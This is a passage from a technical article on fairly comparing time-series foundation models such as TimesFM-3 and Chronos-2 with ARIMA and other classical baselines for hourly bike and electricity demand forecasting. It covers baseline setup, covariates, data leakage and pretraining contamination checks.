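$$y_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[a_k \sin\frac{2\pi k t}{24} + b_k\cos\frac{2\pi k t}{24}\right] + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[\alpha_j \sin\frac{2\pi j t}{168} + \beta_j\cos\frac{2\pi j t}{168}\right] + \eta_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ follows the ARIMA model, and a seasonal period of 1 is now correct because the waves model the seasonal cycles. The documentation of Darts, another Python library, shows how to add the month of the year to AutoARIMA as a single pair of waves. Encoding the hour in the same way would miss one of the two commuter peaks, because one pair produces only one smooth peak a day. Modelling both peaks takes at least two pairs and usually more. The number of pairs can be chosen by comparing AICc across models with the same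 differencing.

Every seventh weekly pair duplicates a daily one and must be dropped, or the regression has no unique solution. A few slow weekly waves also only raise or lower whole days, so Saturday gets a smaller version of Monday's commuter peaks, whereas weekend bike demand often has a single afternoon peak. The simplest solution is to use one set of daily waves for working days and another for weekends and holidays. With six pairs in each set, the model has 24 coefficients and a separate weekend level, instead of 168 values for the hours of the week. Three weeks of data are then less of a problem, because all fifteen working days help to estimate the same curve. A fit normally takes seconds. The curve is fixed over the training period, so after a change such as the start of term the analyst should fit it to recent weeks only.

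MSTL, short for multiple seasonal-trend decomposition using loess (a local smoothing method), separates the cycles before any forecasting takes place:

1. Estimate the daily pattern by smoothing the values for each hour across days, and subtract it.
2. Do the same for the weekly pattern, then return to the daily one and repeat until both settle.
3. Forecast what remains, the trend and the irregular part, with a non-seasonal ARIMA or exponential smoothing.
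4. Add back the latest daily and weekly patterns.

If the remainder's forecast for Monday at 08:00 is 205, and the patterns add 150 for the hour and 40 for its place in the week, the forecast is 395. Unlike the Fourier curve, the patterns can change gradually, and the computation is quick. But MSTL needs at least two full weeks of data, and its smoothing uses values before and after each point. Decomposing the whole series before splitting off the test period therefore leaks future data into the baseline, which biases the comparison in favour of ARIMA rather than the foundation model.

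TBATS combines seasonal waves whose size can change over time, a trend, a transformation that evens out the variation and ARIMA-type errors in one model. It chooses most of its settings automatically by fitting many versions, which makes it slow on long hourly series. The standard version also cannot use weather or holidays as inputs. For hundreds of stations, Fourier terms or MSTL are more practical.

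### Weather, holidays and uneven variation

A regression with ARIMA errors can include covariates in the same way it includes Fourier terms. The analyst adds $\beta_1 x_{1,t} + \beta_2 x_{2,t}$ and so on to the equation, and ARIMA models what they leave unexplained. Electricity use rises in both cold and hot weather, so a single linear temperature term is usually not enough. A common choice is one variable for degrees below about 15 °C and another for degrees above about 22 °C. If Chronos-2 is given a weather forecast, the regression should be given the same one. A short training period may contain no holidays. The analyst then cannot estimate a holiday effect, and the best substitute is to treat a holiday as a Sunday.

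ARIMA also assumes that demand varies by the same amount at all hours, which is untrue of most city series. Hyndman and Khandakar take logarithms of one of their four example series for this reason. Logarithms fail on zeros, which are common at bike stations, but a square root or the logarithm of demand plus one can be used instead. No transformation helps much at the quietest stations, because ARIMA's intervals come from a bell curve that doesn't fit counts of 0, 1 and 2. Only the fully additive versions of exponential smoothing can handle zeros. Point forecasts from these methods may still be useful at such stations, but beating their quantiles there is weak evidence in favor of a foundation model.

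### Averages of several models

Forecasters have long known that an average of several models' forecasts tends to be more accurate than most of them. Suppose four models forecast 360, 390, 420 and 410 trips and the actual count is 400. Their errors average 20 trips, while the mean of their forecasts, 395, is off by 5. As Ebrahim and colleagues note, the mean absolute error of an averaged forecast cannot exceed the average of its members' errors. It can still exceed the error of the best member, though, and one failing model makes the average less accurate.

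SCUM, the simple combination of univariate models, is the combination most often compared with foundation models. Its members are AutoARIMA, exponential smoothing, complex exponential smoothing (a more flexible related method) and Theta, which blends a straight trend with exponential smoothing. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (Olivares, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) uses SCUM as a main baseline for daily to yearly data and computes its quantiles by assuming that the four forecasts are independent. Models fitted to the same history tend to make similar errors on the same days, such as rainy ones, so intervals that assume independence are likely to be too narrow.

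A more basic weakness of SCUM for hourly city demand is that its four models normally take only one seasonal period. If that period is a day, their average also lacks a weekly cycle. A better combination would average the forecasts from ARIMA with Fourier terms, MSTL and a four-week rolling average. These methods model the weekly cycle differently, so their errors are less alike.

Exponential smoothing is worth including as a baseline alongside ARIMA. Hyndman and Khandakar point out that it did better than ARIMA on the seasonal series of the M3 competition, and Hyndman has suggested that ARIMA's wider choice of models adds uncertainty that hurts its forecasts. Ebrahim and colleagues measured this effect in simulations of non-seasonal series with 24 values, where AutoARIMA's error was 10–14% higher than that of an ARIMA given the correct orders.

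### Bergmeir's charge

Bergmeir (2024), in *LLMs and Foundational Models*, checked the results reported in foundation-model papers and, in Hyndman's summary, found that performance was often nowhere near as good as the papers claimed. Their statistical benchmarks were poorly implemented, selective or missing. Papers would, for example, test single models where the original studies had used combinations, and then claim better results. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeking SOTA* that every deep-learning paper should include classical baselines suited to its data. Much of their evidence comes from networks trained on each dataset. On the standard electricity and traffic datasets, for example, one-layer linear models beat elaborate architectures. This evidence supports the need for good baselines more than any conclusion about zero-shot models.

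Olivares and colleagues at Amazon point out that Salesforce's foundation model Moirai had an error 94% below exponential smoothing's on M4's hourly series, but 77% above it on quarterly tourism data. They take this as a reason to doubt how the baselines were run. Nixtla's figures for the M4 hourly series support that doubt. Automatic ARIMA has a MASE of about 0.9 to 1.0 there, and cutting that by 94% would leave almost no error. A faulty exponential smoothing run is a much more likely explanation than a nearly perfect forecast.

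The criticism that statistical baselines are missing applies less to the main benchmarks now than it did in 2024. fev-bench, for example, includes AutoARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta and SCUM. These baselines may still be poorly suited to hourly data, because they use a shorter history and a single seasonal period.

In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (August 2026) advised organisations to first "make sure the statistical baseline is actually well implemented" by asking which benchmarks a paper ran, how it tuned them and whether they had the same advantages, such as averaging, as in the studies that established their reputation. Hyndman also recommends a rolling-origin backtest on the organisation's own data and a comparison of total costs. Hyndman co-authored the AutoARIMA algorithm and so is not a neutral party, but any reader can check these points.

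Hyndman's advice is weakest on cost. He describes statistical models as cheap and fast, which is true for a yearly sales series. On fev-bench, the SCUM ensemble took a median of 149 seconds per 100 series on an ordinary 16-core server, while Chronos-2 took 0.8 seconds on a GPU. These times don't measure relative efficiency because the hardware differs, but an operator with hundreds of hourly series could well find the foundation model cheaper to run.

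### When defaults are a fair baseline

A good reply to Bergmeir is that few operators employ a time-series specialist, and most would run AutoARIMA with its default settings. Ebrahim and colleagues defend automatic selection as "the comparison a practitioner faces", and foundation models usually run on their defaults too. A hand-tuned ARIMA is therefore the wrong baseline for estimating what a small bike-sharing operator would gain by switching to a foundation model.

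The reply holds only if a sensible user would choose those settings. Ebrahim and colleagues gave every classical method the correct seasonal period, because an analyst usually knows that the data are monthly. Bike scheme operators likewise know that demand differs at weekends, so an ARIMA with no season, or with only a daily one, does not represent ordinary practice. An energy utility may already run a regression with weather, holidays and Fourier terms, and a win over default AutoARIMA is no evidence that it should replace that model. Such a win also does not justify a general claim that foundation models beat statistical methods. A paper can cover both uses by running two clearly labelled versions of the baseline, one automatic and one built for daily and weekly cycles.

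### What to report

Readers can judge an ARIMA baseline only if the paper gives the software and its version, the seasonal period, any limits on the search, the length of the history, the covariates, the schedule for updating and refitting, the number of failed fits and the computing time. All of it fits into a few lines. For the Shanghai stations, an adequate (invented) description would be:

> The baseline is AutoARIMA from StatsForecast 2.0.1 with approximation turned off. It uses six pairs of Fourier terms for working days and another six pairs for weekends and holidays. It was fitted separately to each of 684 series, using all data before the forecast origin. New observations were added every hour, and the coefficients were refitted every Monday. Nine fits failed and were replaced with the weekly seasonal naive forecast. The whole run took 50 minutes on 16 cores.

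The paper should also publish the orders that the search selected, so that readers can spot a missing seasonal period if the models have no seasonal or Fourier terms. It should report ARIMA's error next to the weekly seasonal naive forecast's error at each horizon. If ARIMA does clearly worse than the naive forecast a day ahead on a series with a stable weekly pattern, the most likely cause is a faulty setup, and the tester should find the fault before comparing anything with a foundation model.

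## Running a foundation model on equal terms

Running a foundation model takes only a few lines of code, but the settings can change its error more than switching to another model would. Some settings also let the model use information that no operator would have at the forecast origin. A rough idea of how the models work makes both problems easier to spot.

### One series through TimesFM-3

Suppose an operator has twelve weeks of hourly departures from one bike station, or 2,016 values, and wants a forecast for the next week. Ebrahim and colleagues describe how TimesFM-3 processes a series, drawing on Google's documentation and the model's configuration file:

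1. **Scaling.** The model normalises the series, essentially by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that busy and quiet stations have similar ranges. If the mean is 20 departures and the standard deviation 15, a count of 50 becomes 2. The model also removes the trend from strongly trending series.
2. **Patches.** It cuts the series into 63 patches of 32 hours and converts each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers.
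3. **Attention.** Twenty layers update these lists. Attention is a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the data. Some layers apply it over time, so a patch can take in information from earlier patches of the same series. The layers between them apply it across series, so a patch can also take in information from another station or a covariate.
4. **Output.** The model produces the whole horizon in one pass, in patches of 64 hours. A week takes three patches, with 24 hours left over.
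5. **Quantiles.** For every hour the model gives nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reverses the scaling. The median is the point forecast. If its scaled value is 1.2, the forecast is 38 departures.

TimesFM-3 has to infer the daily and weekly cycles from the context because the user does not give it a seasonal period, whereas weekly seasonal naive has the weekly cycle built in.

Chronos-2 standardises each series and then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses extreme values. A peak five standard deviations above the mean becomes 2.3, while a value half a standard deviation above it hardly changes. The model then cuts the series into patches of 16 values and adds the relative position of each value and a marker for missing ones. Ansari and colleagues explain that its attention across series works only within groups that the user defines. The model therefore uses only a station's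 own history unless the station shares a group with others, in which case they can influence each other's forecasts.

| | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 330 million | 120 million |
| Input patch | 32 values | 16 values |
| Longest context | 15,360 values (640 days of hourly data) | 8,192 values (341 days) |
| Quantiles | 9, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 21, from 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Widest forecast interval | 80% | 98% |

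An operator willing to run out of bikes in only one hour out of twenty needs the 0.95 quantile of demand, which TimesFM-3 does not provide.

### How much history to supply

Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues gave Chronos-2 one week of context (168 hours), which contains each hour of the week only once. If last Monday was rainy, the model has no other Monday to compare it with, while a four-week average includes three more. The short context probably made Chronos-2 less accurate in their tests, which would partly offset its advantage over the historical averages, which they never updated.

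*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measured how context length affects forecast error. TimesFM's error fell from 36% with 180 past values to 21% with 1,260, then rose slightly to 22.5% with 2,460. The error of PatchTST, a neural network trained on the data being forecast, rose as the context grew, from 31.5% with 180 values to 52% with 2,460. It is therefore better to let each method use the same available history and to choose its context length on a validation period, because giving every method the same context may be unfair.

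*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) compared contexts of up to 24 hours and found that extending them beyond 12 hours did little to improve electricity load forecasts. None of these contexts included the same weekday a week earlier, so an operator cannot infer from this result whether several weeks of history would help.

The best context length can also depend on the forecast horizon. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) found that TabPFN-TS, a foundation model adapted from one for tables, had different optimal context lengths for forecasts 4 and 24 hours ahead. The four-hour forecasts also used finer data and more frequent updates, so the horizon may not be the only reason for the difference.

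Even the longest contexts may be too short to capture yearly patterns. Chronos-2's context of 341 days does not reach back to the same week last year, so Ansari and colleagues recommend fine-tuning it with a longer context or switching to coarser data. TimesFM-3's limit covers one full year but not two. *Mistral's Timestral is #1 by 0.003 MASE. I ran it* (slabb, 2026), a developer's test on artificial data and Paris weather, reports that the largest Timestral model lost to repeating yesterday's value when it had one summer of context. With three years, it beat every simple method by a third. Demand a few days ahead depends less on last year's values than these results suggest, except around annual events such as Christmas.

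### Calendar and weather inputs

The way a tester gives the model calendar information also matters. In *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) forecast the next 24 hours for nine hourly datasets from energy, transport, road traffic and water supply. They ran each foundation model without covariates and with each of seven encodings of the hour, weekday and holidays.

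Chronos-2 had a MASE of 0.690 without calendar inputs. The worst calendar encoding, which used a separate yes-or-no column for every hour and weekday, raised it to 0.710. The best encoding lowered it to 0.644 by replacing calendar labels with average past demand for the same hour on that type of day. TimesFM-3 was less sensitive to the encoding, with a MASE between 0.626 and 0.654. The two models' best scores differed by less than 3%, while Chronos-2's scores differed by 9% between its best and worst encodings.

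Most of the benefit came on holidays:

| Method | MASE on holidays |
|---|---|
| Weekly seasonal naive | 2.94 |
| Historical average, holidays counted as Sundays | 1.54 |
| Chronos-2 without a calendar | 2.23 |
| Chronos-2 with its best encoding | 1.23 |
| TimesFM-3 without a calendar | 2.12 |
| TimesFM-3 with its best encoding | 1.00 |

The historical average beat both foundation models when only it had a holiday calendar, but lost to both when they had one too. A tester could therefore make either side win on holidays by withholding the calendar from the other.

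Adding covariates does not always improve forecasts. Kreusel and colleagues cite results for t0-beta, The Forecasting Company's model, whose forecasts got worse with covariates on 11 of 30 fev-bench tasks. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Stein (2026) tested whether foundation models can use a leading indicator, a covariate that moves before the target does. Chronos-2 and two other models often used such indicators poorly, both in artificial series that should be trivial to forecast and in real sensor data. Metro arrivals that precede bike departures by an hour are a leading indicator, so an operator can't assume that Chronos-2 will make full use of them. A regression with a lagged metro variable may use them better and belongs in the comparison.

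### Negative forecasts and fine-tuning

Demand for bike trips and its quantiles cannot be negative, but a model's forecasts can be, and TimesFM-3 does not prevent this by default. The tester can replace negative forecasts with zero, which never increases the absolute error because actual demand is zero or more. ARIMA also produces negative forecasts at quiet stations, so its output needs the same correction. The correction does not suit net electricity load, which can fall below zero when rooftop solar panels feed power into the grid.

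Fine-tuning continues a model's training on the tester's own data, so the resulting forecasts are no longer zero-shot and need their own row in the results. AutoGluon's version of Chronos-2 fine-tunes for 1,000 steps by default and adjusts only a small set of added parameters. In Ansari and colleagues' simulations of German river flow, fine-tuning brought Chronos-2 level with a specialised ensemble of neural networks that had clearly beaten the zero-shot version. But Stein found that fine-tuning improved Chronos-2 on some basic patterns and made it worse on others, so a model fine-tuned on ordinary weeks may handle unusual ones less well. The training data must end before the test period, and choosing when to stop training requires separate validation data.

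### What each method may use at the origin

A fair comparison gives each method the same chance to use the information available at the origin, even though simple methods will ignore some of it:

| Information | Seasonal naive, historical average | ARIMA | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest values | Copied or averaged afresh at each origin | Added to the fitted model at each origin | Included in the context |
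| Calendar | Holidays treated as Sundays | Regression variables | Covariates with known future values |
| Weather forecasts issued by the origin | Not used | Regression variables | Covariates with known future values |
| Neighbouring stations, up to the origin | Not used | Lagged regression variables | Past-only covariates or a shared group |
| Refits | New average at each origin | On a stated schedule, using earlier data only | None for zero-shot; ARIMA's schedule if fine-tuned |

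Testers can learn more by running the comparison twice, once with past demand alone and once with all permitted inputs. Otherwise, if a foundation model with a weather forecast beats an ARIMA without one, readers cannot tell whether the model or the weather forecast made the difference. On fev-bench, sharing information between related series and covariates raised Chronos-2's skill score against seasonal naive by 4.1 percentage points, to 35.5%, so most of its lead came from each series' own history.

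### Future values among the inputs

Using the weather that actually occurred is a common form of leakage. If a tester supplies Saturday's measured temperature to a forecast made on Thursday, the model gets a perfect weather forecast, which no operator has. In Ansari and colleagues' river simulations, Chronos-2's median accuracy score rose from 0.15 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect, when it received the recorded rain, sunlight and temperature for the year it was predicting. That comparison was fair because the rival models also used recorded weather and the task was simulation. In a demand forecast, the same inputs would make the model look far more accurate than it could be in practice.

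An archive of weather forecasts solves the problem only if it records when each forecast was issued. In *TimesFM-3 turns the forecast cutoff into an API boundary*, Nakamura (2026) describes drafting an input table that recorded the time of the weather but not when the forecast was issued. A backtest with such a table can use a later, corrected forecast that was not yet available at the time. A temperature forecast for Saturday at 9 am therefore also needs its issue time, such as Thursday at noon. Demand data can cause the same problem when operators revise them. For their disease forecasts, Ansari and colleagues used snapshots of the data as they stood at the time.

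Giving the model future values of other series is just as unfair. Suppose a tester forecasts departures at one station for 8 am and supplies arrivals elsewhere for 9 am as a covariate. Many of those arrivals are the end of trips that the tester is trying to forecast. In the New York bike data, Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues used drop-offs to help predict pick-ups and the reverse. They call the second series a "known covariate", which normally means its future values are known, but they also write that they supplied it "at previous time steps". If they supplied only past values, the input was fair. In software, the only difference may be whether a column also appears in the table of future inputs.

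### Sharing information across a batch

To save time, forecasting software runs many series through a model as a batch. Normally this does not affect the results. Ebrahim and colleagues found that TimesFM-3 gave practically the same quantiles whether a series was run alone or in a batch. However, Chronos-2 has a mode called cross-learning that puts the whole batch in one group, so the series influence one another's forecasts.

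Cross-learning is legitimate when the batch contains many stations with the same forecast origin, but risky when it contains overlapping test windows from one station. For example, if one window's forecast origin is 6 pm on Thursday and another's is 6 pm on Friday, the Friday window's context includes all 24 hours to be forecast from Thursday. Chronos-2 receives relative positions rather than dates, so the two windows look like related series, one running 24 steps ahead of the other.

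Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos-2 on artificial series with this kind of delayed relationship, and report that it captures delays of up to about 30 steps best. The model could therefore use the Friday window to forecast the Thursday one. It is unclear how much this would improve the forecast, because Stein found that Chronos-2 often makes poor use of leading indicators.

Whether cross-learning is on by default depends on the software. Ansari and colleagues state in their user guide that it is off unless the user turns it on, and they recommend testing with and without it. In AutoGluon it is on by default, with batches of 256, and the results then depend on the batch size, according to its documentation. Two testers who both report "Chronos-2 with default settings" may therefore have run it in different modes.

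Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues turned cross-learning on in every experiment and moved the test window forward one step at a time. Their method description does not specify whether a batch held many stations at one origin or many origins for one station, which could leak later values into earlier forecasts. Some of their results are consistent with such a leak. For hourly bike flows in New York, Chronos-2's mean absolute error was 4.78 trips one hour ahead and 4.76 three hours ahead. Errors normally grow with the horizon, and that of Rodrigues's corrected average rose from 5.10 to 5.56 over the same horizons. But for traffic speeds in one Californian dataset, Chronos-2's error also grew with the horizon, from 2.25 to 2.90, so the flat errors in New York may have another cause. Running their public code with cross-learning off would help show whether there was a leak.

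Testers can check for leaks of this kind by choosing one origin, replacing every later demand value with an absurd number such as 99,999, and running the program again. The forecast from that origin should stay the same, apart from rounding differences. If it changes, future values are reaching the model through a covariate, the scaling or the batch. The test does not detect leakage through pretraining, because that information is already in the model's parameters.

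### Settings and versions

Each setting chosen on the test data can make a model look better than it is. Trying all eight calendar options for Chronos-2 on the test data and reporting only the best would show an error 7% lower than without a calendar. Part of that gain is real, since several encodings based on past demand did about equally well. But picking the best option separately for each dataset, context length and batch size would add a good deal of luck. Testers should choose settings on a validation period, and do the same for the baselines, for example when deciding how many weeks to average. If there is no time for validation, fixing one sensible configuration in advance is fairer than tuning only one side.

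A model can also change between two runs of the same test. TimeGPT runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can replace it, and outsiders can rerun an old version only if the provider keeps it available. Testers should record the model name and the date of every run, and publish the forecasts so that others can at least recompute the errors. Downloaded models are easier to keep unchanged, but AutoGluon, for example, loads the current default version of Chronos-2 unless the user specifies a revision. Testers should also give the version of the forecasting library, as Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues do, because its defaults can change too.

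### Computing cost and licences

A rolling-origin backtest takes time even with a zero-shot model, which needs no training. Chronos-2 has to process the whole context again whenever a new value arrives, because it cannot update an earlier forecast. At 0.8 seconds per 100 series, forecasting Shanghai's 684 series from 840 origins would take about 77 minutes on a mid-range GPU, not much less than the hour and a half of fitting for an ARIMA refitted weekly on a 16-core server. Chronos-2's speed advantage is therefore much smaller over an ARIMA refitted on a sensible schedule than over one refitted every hour.

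Foundation models also differ widely in speed. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* measured 0.022 seconds per forecast for Chronos-2 and 1.136 seconds for TabPFN-TS on 24-hour heat forecasts with twelve weeks of hourly context. At TabPFN-TS's speed, the Shanghai backtest would take more than a week. A fair comparison of computing time includes fitting, refits, tuning and failed runs, and specifies the hardware.

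A licence may rule out a model regardless of its accuracy. Google Research's download page, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists the model under a non-commercial licence. A university can benchmark TimesFM-3, but a private bike-sharing company cannot simply adopt it, even if it forecasts best. Chronos-2's licence allows commercial use, according to *Forecasting Multiple Time Series*. For a private company, the useful comparison is between its current method and the best foundation model it is allowed to run.

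## Checking whether the model has seen the test data

The test with absurd future values cannot show what a model learned during pretraining. ARIMA and seasonal naive have no pretraining and use only the history that the tester supplies. If a foundation model has seen the test period, part of its lead over them may disappear when an operator uses it to forecast next week's demand.

### Direct and indirect leakage

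Leakage is direct when the test series itself was in the pretraining data. For example, Salesforce trained an early version of its Moirai model on Seattle road traffic data that the GIFT-Eval benchmark later used as a test. A good score on that data may partly reflect memorization.

Leakage is indirect when the developer excluded the test series from training but included a correlated series from the same dates. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible case in Melbourne. One public dataset contains the city's pedestrian counts, with a test period at the end of April 2020, and another contains its weather records from 2010 to May 2021. A model trained on the weather data could have learned which days in the test period were wet, though nobody has shown that any model did.

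A model can score better when its training data covers the test period, even if it has never seen the series it is tested on. Amat Rodrigo and Escobar Ortiz, whose results Meyer and colleagues report, trained two models on bus, train and road traffic in Madrid and tested both on metro ridership, which neither had seen. One model's training data ended when the metro test period began, and the other's continued to the end of that period. The first model had a mean absolute error of 439, and the second had an error of 248, or 43% lower.

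Madrid was close to a worst case because nearly all the training series moved with the metro. A foundation model's training data are far more mixed. Meyer and colleagues therefore trained a small network on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and had it forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, through the crash of early 2020. Extending the training data for those seven indices through 2020 lowered the average error up to 1 May by about 12% and improved the forecast in eight of ten runs. After 1 May it made no difference on average. This suggests that indirect leakage improves forecasts most when an unusual event affects many series at once, such as a storm, strike or lockdown in city data.

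### How much of the public data is compromised

Meyer and colleagues traced the datasets behind 22 foundation models published up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6%, about 24, had never been used to train any of the models. This is a serious problem for ranking all 22 models, but less serious for comparing one foundation model with ARIMA, because that comparison only needs data the one model hasn't seen.

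A dataset of Australian electricity demand has been used inconsistently across foundation models. Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on it, Moirai was trained on the earlier part and tested on the later part, and Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it as unseen data. Comparing all five models on this dataset will therefore give some an advantage unrelated to how well they forecast.

Dataset names don't reliably show which datasets overlap. The dataset "elecdemand" contains part of the same Australian data, with the values divided by 1,000. A collection of electricity readings from 2011 to 2014 is called "Electricity" in two repositories and "ECL" in a third. Different data can also share a name. Two repositories have a 2015 ride-hailing dataset with the same name and cited source, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips. Developers can also miss overlaps in their own data. Meyer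 and colleagues noticed that an hourly traffic dataset seems to be in both the pretraining data and the published test results of the first TimesFM.

To measure the gain from direct leakage, they used an experiment by GIFT-Eval's developers, who compared the early Moirai with a version trained on data that excluded the benchmark's test sets. On five-minute Seattle traffic data, the version that had seen the test data had these advantages:

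| Model size | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3% lower error | 3% | 7% |
| Base | 20% | 49% | 36% |
| Large | 20% | 61% | 43% |

Larger networks can memorise more, which fits this pattern. But the two versions also differed in the rest of their training data, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. On taxi data from Shenzhen, the version with leakage was worse at the medium horizon for all three model sizes.

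Meyer and colleagues put the average gain over four datasets at 8 percentage points for short horizons, 15 for medium and 29 for long. These averages are doubtful because six pairs of results for hourly Seattle traffic reappear under another dataset, shifted by one horizon. This looks like a copying error. The table above uses none of the repeated figures.

They also found leakage in published comparisons. One benchmark included three test sets that some of its models had trained on. On those sets, these models beat the others by 47% to 184%. (An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figures presumably show how much higher the other models' errors were.) On the datasets without leakage, the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14%. The size of the gain varies so much that no single correction would make a contaminated result usable.

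### Victoria in 2014 and 2024

The clearest example for electricity demand is a user guide to skforecast, a Python forecasting library. It tests eight foundation models on hourly demand in the state of Victoria, with 61 one-day forecasts from 31 October to 30 December 2014. Each model received about three weeks of history. Models that accept covariates also received a holiday marker and the temperature that actually occurred.

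Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) point out in *t0*, The Forecasting Company's technical report on its models, that GIFT-Eval's public pretraining corpus contains this series twice, once under its full name and once as "elecdemand". Their own t0-alpha and many other models were trained on that corpus, so the team repeated the test with new data for the same weeks of 2024. No real series in the corpus reaches 2022, so t0-alpha cannot have learned the new period from it.

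Every model's error at least doubled. Read alone, that looks like proof that the models had memorised 2014. But the error of the 24-hour seasonal naive forecast also rose, from 330.6 to 614.6 megawatts, and it can't memorise anything. The later period was simply harder to forecast. The fairer comparison is how far each model was below seasonal naive in each year:

| Model | Error in 2014 (MW) | Error in 2024 (MW) | Below seasonal naive, 2014 | Below seasonal naive, 2024 |
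|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-ICL | 139.9 | 358.2 | 58% | 42% |
| t0-alpha | 144.1 | 379.6 | 56% | 38% |
| Chronos-2 (small) | 160.1 | 369.4 | 52% | 40% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 188.3 | 476.6 | 43% | 22% |
| Nori | 193.3 | 388.6 | 42% | 37% |
| Moirai-2.0 (small) | 196.8 | 456.9 | 40% | 26% |
| TabICL | 210.8 | 463.1 | 36% | 25% |

All seven leads shrank, by 5 to 21 percentage points. TimesFM-2.5 fell from fourth to seventh in the ranking, and t0-alpha fell from second to third.

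Leakage could explain the smaller leads, but so could a change in demand itself. TabICL's developers pretrained it on artificial tables, so it cannot have seen Victoria's demand in either year, yet its lead fell by 12 points. The small Chronos-2 lost the same amount, and t0-alpha lost 18. Rooftop solar panels became much more common in Victoria between the two years, which makes demand on the grid depend on cloud cover, and none of the models received cloud data. One unexposed model is not enough to determine exactly how much of the loss came from each cause, but most of t0-alpha's loss could have come from the harder period.

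The models also kept a clear lead in 2024. With eleven months of history instead of three weeks, the full-size Chronos-2 had an error of 324 megawatts, 47% below seasonal naive. The foundation models' lead over a copy of yesterday's demand can therefore be explained without assuming that they memorized the test data. The test included neither a weekly rule nor a good ARIMA with the same temperatures, so it can't show whether the foundation models would have beaten them.

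### A checking procedure

1. **Trace the source.** Find out where the test data were first published, and look for every copy in the model's declared training data. Compare the values as well as the names. Dividing each series by its mean reveals a rescaled copy, and adding up hours into days reveals one at another frequency. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues argue that an hourly and a daily version of the same series should count as the same data.
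2. **Compare the dates.** The test should begin after the latest training data of every model in the comparison, whatever those data describe. If a developer gives no dates, the release date is the safe substitute. For TimesFM-3, Google Research lists GIFT-Eval's pretraining corpus without the parts that overlap with fev-bench, Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google searches up to the end of 2022, and artificial and augmented data. By this account, demand from 2024 onwards is later than all of the model's real training data.
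3. **Prefer later data to data that are merely unpublished.** An operator's private bike counts from 2021 rule out direct leakage. They do not rule out indirect leakage, because the model may have seen the city's weather or road traffic for 2021.
4. **Compare an old period with a new one.** Use the same months, context and covariates, and express each error relative to the same baseline. Include at least one model that cannot have seen the old period. If the suspect model loses far more of its lead than that one, leakage is a likely cause.

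When the check finds an overlap, the simplest remedy is to drop the dataset for that model and say so. fev-bench keeps the task but replaces the model's score with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older foundation model. For t0-alpha, Meyer, Sole and colleagues declared eight overlapping tasks out of 100, which lowered its skill score from 42.9% to 42.2%. The rule works only if developers know and disclose what they trained on. Testing on simulated series doesn't require this disclosure, but the series may not behave like real demand.

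### A test on data from 2026

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) followed the third step in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*. They compared six foundation models with four classical methods and three models trained on each dataset. The forecasts ran from 1 January 2026 and covered seven groups of series, including Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality and exchange rates. A foundation model was clearly ahead in five groups. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from any other.

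The remaining group, 46 hourly series of electricity load and generation in Denmark, is the closest to city demand:

| Method | MASE | Average rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 1.045 | 5.04 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.155 | 5.78 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.157 | 5.70 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.183 | 6.35 |
| Seasonal naive (24 hours) | 1.443 | 10.39 |

Theta, one of the methods in the SCUM combination, ranked first, but its lead over the best foundation models was not statistically significant. Chronos-2's error was 20% lower than seasonal naive's but only 2% lower than AutoARIMA's. This is weak evidence about electricity in general, because the test covered only 48 hours, and the first 24 were New Year's Day. Moghadasi and Ghaderi read the result as no evidence that foundation models do better, which is a weaker claim than saying they do worse.

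Their claim that every model predates the test is wrong for TimesFM-3, which Google Research announced on 31 August 2026, eight months after the forecast origin. According to the developer, the model's training data end before the test period, but the release date cannot confirm this. The error hardly affects the overall findings, since TimesFM-2.5, released in September 2025, did almost as well in most groups.

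Ebrahim and colleagues made a similar check with 101 monthly American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. AutoARIMA had a mean MASE of 0.540 and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both beat seasonal naive, which had 0.857. Monthly economic data have little of the daily pattern found in city demand, so this result is better evidence of the value of testing on unseen data than of how well these models forecast bike or power demand.

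### Forecasts lodged in advance

A tester who uses data from after a model's release can still see the outcomes when choosing settings. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, therefore distinguishes its main test from a separate log of forecasts. The main test uses hours after the release of Timestral, but its forecasts were made when the outcomes were already known. Only the log rules out settings chosen with hindsight, because a scheduled program issues its forecasts while most of the 96 target hours are still to come.

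*TS-Arena* (2025), a platform from the same group at Paderborn University as Meyer and Kaltenpoth, turns such logs into a public contest. A round for hourly German electricity load works like this:

1. At 9:00 UTC the platform opens the round and gives every participant the latest 1,000 hourly values for each series.
2. Participants submit forecasts for the next three days.
3. The round closes at 9:59, before the next hourly value exists. The platform rejects anything later.
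4. After three days, it compares the forecasts with the outcomes and computes each model's MASE.

The platform also stores the data as it was at each moment, so later corrections cannot enter the history. This design prevents both kinds of leakage.

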